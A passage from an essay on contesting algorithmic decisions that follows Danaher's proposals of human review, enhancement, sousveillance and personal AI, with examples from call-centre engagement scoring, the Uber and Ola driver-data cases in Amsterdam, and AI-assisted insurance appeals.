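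The reviewer can check several things. She can confirm that the recordings are of the right person, that the software added up the scores correctly and that the company applies the same limit to everyone. Suppose she discovers that the employee had a faulty headset for ten of the calls and scored 20 on each, but 61 on each of the other 30. The original average was

(10 × 20 + 30 × 61) / 40 = 50.75.

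Without the ten bad recordings, the score is 61. The employee gets her bonus, and the right to contest has worked as intended without anyone having to know how the software measures engagement.

Suppose the headset was fine and the employee says the score is wrong because she was concentrating on her customers' problems. The vendor explains that she would have scored 62 if the pitch of her voice had varied 15% more. The reviewer could confirm this by altering the recordings and running the software again. The explanation is concise and easy to understand, and might satisfy the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard. But it only describes how the software uses pitch, and the employee is disputing whether a flat voice means she was not engaged.

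The reviewer could listen to the calls herself, but if she thought the employee sounded bored, that would only be another onlooker's impression, like those the vendor probably used to train the software. She could ask the employee how she felt, but the employee has a bonus at stake and may not remember a call from three weeks ago. No record exists of how engaged the employee really was, so the reviewer has nothing to check the score against.

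Credit scores are easier to check than engagement scores. The Austrian woman could have shown that she had always paid her phone bills. A lender can find out over thousands of loans whether people with low scores default more often, although it can't observe what the people it refused would have done. Nothing that happens after a phone call will show whether the employee was engaged during it.

The GDPR's right to correct inaccurate data may not help her either. She can correct a wrong date of birth, but her employer could say that its record is accurate because the software did give her 50.75. She would have to argue that the record is a claim about her, and then prove it false.

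The reviewer could instead look at measures of the employee's work, such as how many problems she solved and how many customers had to ring again. This evidence might justify paying the bonus, but it would not show that the score was wrong, since a bored employee can solve problems too. It would mainly raise the question of why the company doesn't base the bonus on solved problems.

A conscientious reviewer might therefore conclude that the company should stop using the score. That conclusion would apply to every colleague who lost a bonus, including those who never complained. But the company has asked her to decide one employee's case, and she probably has the authority to restore only that employee's bonus.

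## Accommodation by equipping citizens: enhancement, sousveillance and personal AI

People who ask for a human review usually depend on others to understand the system for them. Danaher therefore considers how citizens could come to understand it themselves, through biomedical enhancement, recording the authorities, or using their own algorithms. When he wrote in 2016, personal AI was mostly a proposal. By late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, and some had agents that acted for them.

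### Biomedical enhancement

Danaher takes the idea of enhancement from his 2013 paper, which defined epistemic enhancement as any biomedical intervention meant to improve people's capacity to acquire knowledge, including moral knowledge. It might be a drug or a brain implant that helps people to remember more facts or to calm emotions that distort their judgement. If everyone could have such enhancements, experts would have less of an advantage.

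Enhancement might also address Zarsky's worry about biased officials. If an intervention weakened a customs officer's unconscious bias and improved her reasoning, she could overrule a search program without making the searches less fair.

Danaher still finds the enhancement proposal unpersuasive. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Agar between modest enhancement, which brings people up to or slightly beyond the current limits of human ability, and radical enhancement, which takes them far past those limits. Modest enhancement could make the café owner as capable as the best tax inspector, but even the best inspector can't follow a model that combines billions of pieces of data.

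The available enhancement drugs and devices also had modest effects that scientists didn't fully understand, and wealthy people might get better ones first. Even an enhanced citizen would need someone to teach her how the tax office's system worked. It seems odd to ask people to alter their brains so that a government can use a complicated program, when the government could often choose a simpler one.

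### Sousveillance

Sousveillance means watching from below, rather than from above as in surveillance. Steve Mann, the engineer who founded the movement, argues that ordinary people with wearable cameras can correct the imbalance of information between themselves and officials. For example, if a benefits office accuses a woman of missing an appointment, she can prove her case with a recording of the clerk changing the date. Mann would combine such recordings with freedom of information laws that give people access to an institution's internal rules.

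Danaher replies that recording a decision is different from understanding it. If a program had cut the woman's benefits because of a risk score, her camera would show a clerk reading the score from a screen. Danaher concludes that no amount of sousveillance can redress the imbalance when complex algorithms determine the reasons for a decision.

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola have since tested this in practice. Uber drivers began by simply asking passengers what they had paid. One learned that his passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that Uber then banned such questions. Drivers could still use the GDPR to request the company's own records. This isn't strictly sousveillance, because the company made the records, but the aim is the same.

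### What the Amsterdam courts ordered

Both companies controlled their drivers' data from the Netherlands, so British drivers and one driver from Portugal sued them in Amsterdam. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data, supported the cases.

The first rulings, in 2021, were mixed. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory* that the district court classed Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions. EU Law Analysis (2021) describes the Ola case as the first in which a court made an organisation explain the logic of a fully automated decision under the GDPR. But the drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud lost, because they did not contest Uber's account of how it had made the decisions and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven.

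A company's account of its own software is hard to contest without information from the company. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that the drivers' organisations complained about this circularity. Drivers had to show that a decision was automated before they could demand to know how it worked.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view in April 2023. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, Uber's software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two employees then made the final decision. For three of the four dismissed drivers, Uber could not show how the employees had influenced the outcome or that anyone had asked for the drivers' side. The court found that those dismissals were fully automated and broke Article 22. In the fourth case there had been an interview beforehand, so the court accepted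 that a human had probably played a real part.

On the same day, the court decided two more cases about access to data. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that Uber had to explain how it used drivers' data to set pay and allocate trips, and that Ola had to explain its earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". The court rejected both companies' trade secrecy arguments. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. Where drivers were entitled to machine-readable data, a PDF was not enough because software cannot easily process it.

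Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 the district court found that it had still not properly explained two of the dismissals. Penalties of €4,000 a day had by then reached €584,000, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records, which amounts to

€584,000 / €4,000 = 146 days.

The court was satisfied with Uber's explanation to a third driver, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023). Uber could evidently explain a dismissal when it chose to, which suggests that the software's complexity was not the main obstacle.

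A separate complaint, made on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, led to a much larger penalty six years later. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically blocking drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. CNIL, France's data protection authority, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that no human had taken part in these decisions. Uber has stopped the violations but is appealing against the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

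### What drivers learned from their data

A driver who asks Uber for his data typically receives 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them tables from different parts of the company's systems. Binns and colleagues found that these files were hard to understand without a lot of cleaning and interpretation. For example, the payments had no trip number, so the researchers had to match them to trips by comparing the times. So far the case supports Danaher, since the drivers had the data but still couldn't see what it meant.

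The researchers spent two years working with Worker Info Exchange to find out what changed when Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in Britain in 2023. They combined the records of 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber had previously kept a fixed 25% of each fare. Under the new system, the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary separately, and Uber removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly statements.

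Uber said its share had remained stable. Its mean share per trip did stay at 25%, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips it kept more than half. It also tended to keep a larger share of more expensive fares, which doesn't show up in an average of percentages. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it has kept £1 + £16 = £17 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 34%. In the real data, what Uber kept after paying drivers rose from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of driving, though part of that rise may be inflation.

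Drivers' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

These figures count the time drivers spend waiting for a trip, which Uber does not pay for. Between 2020 and 2024 drivers earned an average of £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition of working time, but £15.98 when waiting is included. The 15 drivers at a workshop called the lower figure on the graph "the real line". They also helped choose the study's questions, so they had some part in deciding what the experts would measure.

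The drivers who volunteered their data for the study, out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain, may have had more problems than most. Demand and the number of drivers also changed during the period, so Binns and colleagues cannot say how much dynamic pricing contributed to the fall in pay.

They also conclude that drivers' old knowledge of what trips pay became much less useful. A model trained on 2022 trips failed completely to predict pay in 2023, while one trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well. But a model trained on 2017 trips predicted 2023 pay quite well, which is hard to explain if dynamic pricing had made all the old patterns useless. Changes in how Uber recorded its data in 2022 may account for some of the failure.

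American drivers have pooled their data in a similar way. In *FairFare* (2025), Dana Calacci and colleagues describe a tool that collects ride records for labour organisers. In one organisation's data, passengers paid an average of $24.71 a ride, while drivers received $13.60 in base pay and $2.82 in tips. According to Binns and colleagues, the project influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it.

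Danaher was therefore too pessimistic about what people can learn by watching the powerful. People in both projects found out how the money was divided without needing to understand the pricing algorithm. But the results describe only the system as a whole, and a driver still can't tell why Uber offered him £9 for a particular trip. The drivers also needed researchers to interpret the files, although they could choose experts who were on their side.

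In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange took the dispute over individual offers to court in Amsterdam, leading a claim for about 241,000 drivers in the EU and Britain. The claim alleges that Uber illegally uses profiles of drivers to set their pay. The Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* quotes a Rotterdam driver who believes the algorithm learns the lowest price he will accept. Uber denies adjusting offers to an individual driver's behaviour, and only Uber has the records that could settle the question.

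### Partnership with one's own algorithms

Danaher's last proposal adds analysis to sousveillance by giving each person a private AI assistant that could study the systems affecting their life and explain them. He raises three objections to the proposal.

Data-mining mostly benefits whoever controls large collections of data, and an individual has only her own. The Uber case supports this. A good AI agent in 2026 could probably match a driver's payments to his trips without a research team, but his files would not show what Uber had offered other drivers for the same trip. Drivers would have to pool their data to learn that.

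Danaher also points out that most people could not build an assistant, so they would depend on those who could, and epistocracy would return. This has become more plausible because a few companies make the strongest models. A citizen can get a second opinion from a competitor's assistant more easily than from a second expert witness, but the two assistants may have similar training and make the same mistake.

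His third objection is that people would defer to their assistants. They would then receive good advice without understanding the decisions that govern them, and he thinks such partnerships might even hasten the threat of algocracy. The two hiring experiments described earlier suggest that how much people defer varies with the task, but the participants were judging other people. Someone may check advice more carefully when her own benefits are at stake, or she may be too worried and tired to question it.

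A philosopher might reply that the assistant's understanding is also the user's. According to Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind thesis, mental processes can extend beyond the brain into the tools a person uses. Danaher gives the example of an email folder that works as part of his memory. By the same reasoning, a citizen and her assistant might together understand a tax model that she could not understand alone.

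Danaher answers that the thesis is too controversial to support a solution to a political problem. He also thinks that, even if it is true, legitimate participation requires conscious understanding of the reasons for a decision. Someone who uses a calculator gets the right answer without being conscious of the steps, and Danaher expects the same of other computerised partners.

The comparison fits an assistant that only says "you should appeal". It fits less well when the user can ask why, ask for an example and keep asking until she can explain the point herself. She would then have the conscious understanding Danaher wants, as long as what the assistant told her was true.

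He also briefly considers integrating algorithms into people's bodies, perhaps by replacing parts of the brain with artificial ones or copying minds onto computers. This is highly speculative and might not help. A human mind merely preserved in a new form might understand algorithmic systems no better than before, and if people's minds were joined to the systems, there might no longer be separate individuals with a claim to take part in decisions.

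### The chess example

Danaher's evidence about deference comes from chess. Computers overtook the best human players in the late 1990s, but people then began competing in teams with them. He wrote that these teams were playing better chess than people or computers alone. The economist Tyler Cowen had observed that top-ranked players were not always the best partners, because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer.

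This no longer describes chess well. Engines improved so much during the 2010s that a person who overrules one in an ordinary timed game is now far more likely to spoil its move than to improve it. It is hard to say exactly when teams lost their advantage, because few tournaments had teams and unaided engines compete on equal terms. People may still contribute something in correspondence chess, where players can study a move for days with an engine's help, but most games at the top level end in draws.

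The change undermines the hope that people would remain useful by working alongside machines, at least in chess. It also strengthens Danaher's point about deference, since a team now does best when its human member follows almost all of the engine's recommendations, which they can do without understanding the games.

A citizen contesting a public decision has something to contribute even if her AI assistant reasons better than she does. A café owner facing a tax audit, for example, has to tell the assistant that she also takes payments for the bakery next door, and only she can decide whether she would rather fight the audit or pay and forget about it. Chess is different because the engine has complete information about the board and everyone agrees that the aim is checkmate.

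Chess players also use engines to study between games, working out why a move failed and trying alternatives, and then play without help. Danaher's argument leaves out this use. A citizen could prepare for a hearing with an AI assistant in the same way.

### AI help with insurance appeals

Health insurance in the United States offers an early test of personal AI, because insurers deny many claims and patients rarely appeal. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that patients with insurance bought through the exchanges created by the 2010 health reform appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and that insurers upheld their decision in 66% of those appeals.

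Appeals succeed far more often in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public programme that mainly covers older people. In 2024 its insurers refused 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance. IntuitionLabs' *AI prior authorization appeals templates* reports that patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of these refusals and that 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. That left more than 3.6 million refusals unchallenged. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the unchallenged refusals may have been justified more often. But if even a quarter of them were wrong, about 900,000 requests were wrongly refused and never appealed.

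Vollers (2025) reports in *AI vs. AI* that several companies and charities now offer AI tools to help patients contest such decisions or understand their bills. One company, Claimable, charges $50 for an appeal letter that combines medical and legal arguments. It claims a 75% success rate, according to WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*.

That figure looks excellent compared with the 34% for marketplace plans but unremarkable compared with the 81% for Medicare Advantage. Claimable's customers differ from both groups in their insurers and illnesses, and they cared enough about their cases to pay. To find out how much the AI helps, researchers would have to compare similar patients who appealed with and without it. The tools may do more good by persuading people to appeal at all. A patient who would otherwise have given up gains a lot from a few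 minutes' work on an appeal, even if her chance of winning is only one in three.

A patient who uses software to write to her insurer may not gain much understanding. She can send a letter full of medical studies that she has not read and could not defend if the insurer called her. She would also struggle to notice if the software had invented a study or misread her policy. In Danaher's terms, she has taken part in the procedure without comprehending it, though she can check what the letter says about her own symptoms and treatment.

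Jennifer Oliva, a law professor interviewed in PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, expects insurers to respond with more AI of their own and would prefer a system that prevented illegal denials. Suppose an insurer has ten people who each read 100 appeals a year. If AI tools increase the number of appeals from 1,000 to 20,000, each person must read 2,000, and the insurer will be tempted to let software read them instead. Software would then be judging appeals written by other software, and the human review that patients had a right to might become a formality.

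### Review combined with personal AI

Danaher thought the most viable solution might be a combination of human review and enhancement, which for him includes partnership with machines. The law would restrict governments to systems that at least the most capable people could understand. Enhancement would then enable everyone else to understand them too, so that power did not pass to a small group of experts. He was pessimistic about this plan because he doubted that the enhancements could be developed and widely distributed in time.

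Personal AI now seems a better candidate for the second role than drugs or implants. People already have it, and it can teach them as well as answer their questions, which meets part of Danaher's requirement for public education about algorithmic systems. It also lowers the barrier that troubled Chomanski, because citizens can ask what a program does without learning to read code. Access is still unequal because some people can't afford the best models and others can't use them easily.

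But an assistant can explain a decision only if it can examine the information behind it. If the tax office disclosed the factors behind the café owner's score and the records it had used, her assistant could find the discrepancy between card payments and declared sales, and she could recognise the difference as the bakery's money. Without that disclosure, the assistant could only guess, and a fluent guess might mislead her more than no explanation. Personal AI therefore depends on the other half of Danaher's combination. Uber's drivers needed years of litigation to establish what the company had to tell them, and no assistant could have produced that information.

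Even with full disclosure, the café owner could have her agent handle the audit and never look at the file. She might get the same result as if she had studied it. Danaher would count this as a loss of participation, although she would still be better off than someone who could not find out the reasons. But if nearly everyone delegated this way, few people would notice when a rule was unfair to others, because each agent would be set up to win its owner's case.

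The combination works least well for judgements about people's inner lives. The call centre employee who contested her "engagement" score could ask a personal AI assistant to run another emotion recognition model on the same recordings. If that model scored her much higher, she would have a reason to doubt the first score, but no better evidence of how engaged she had been.
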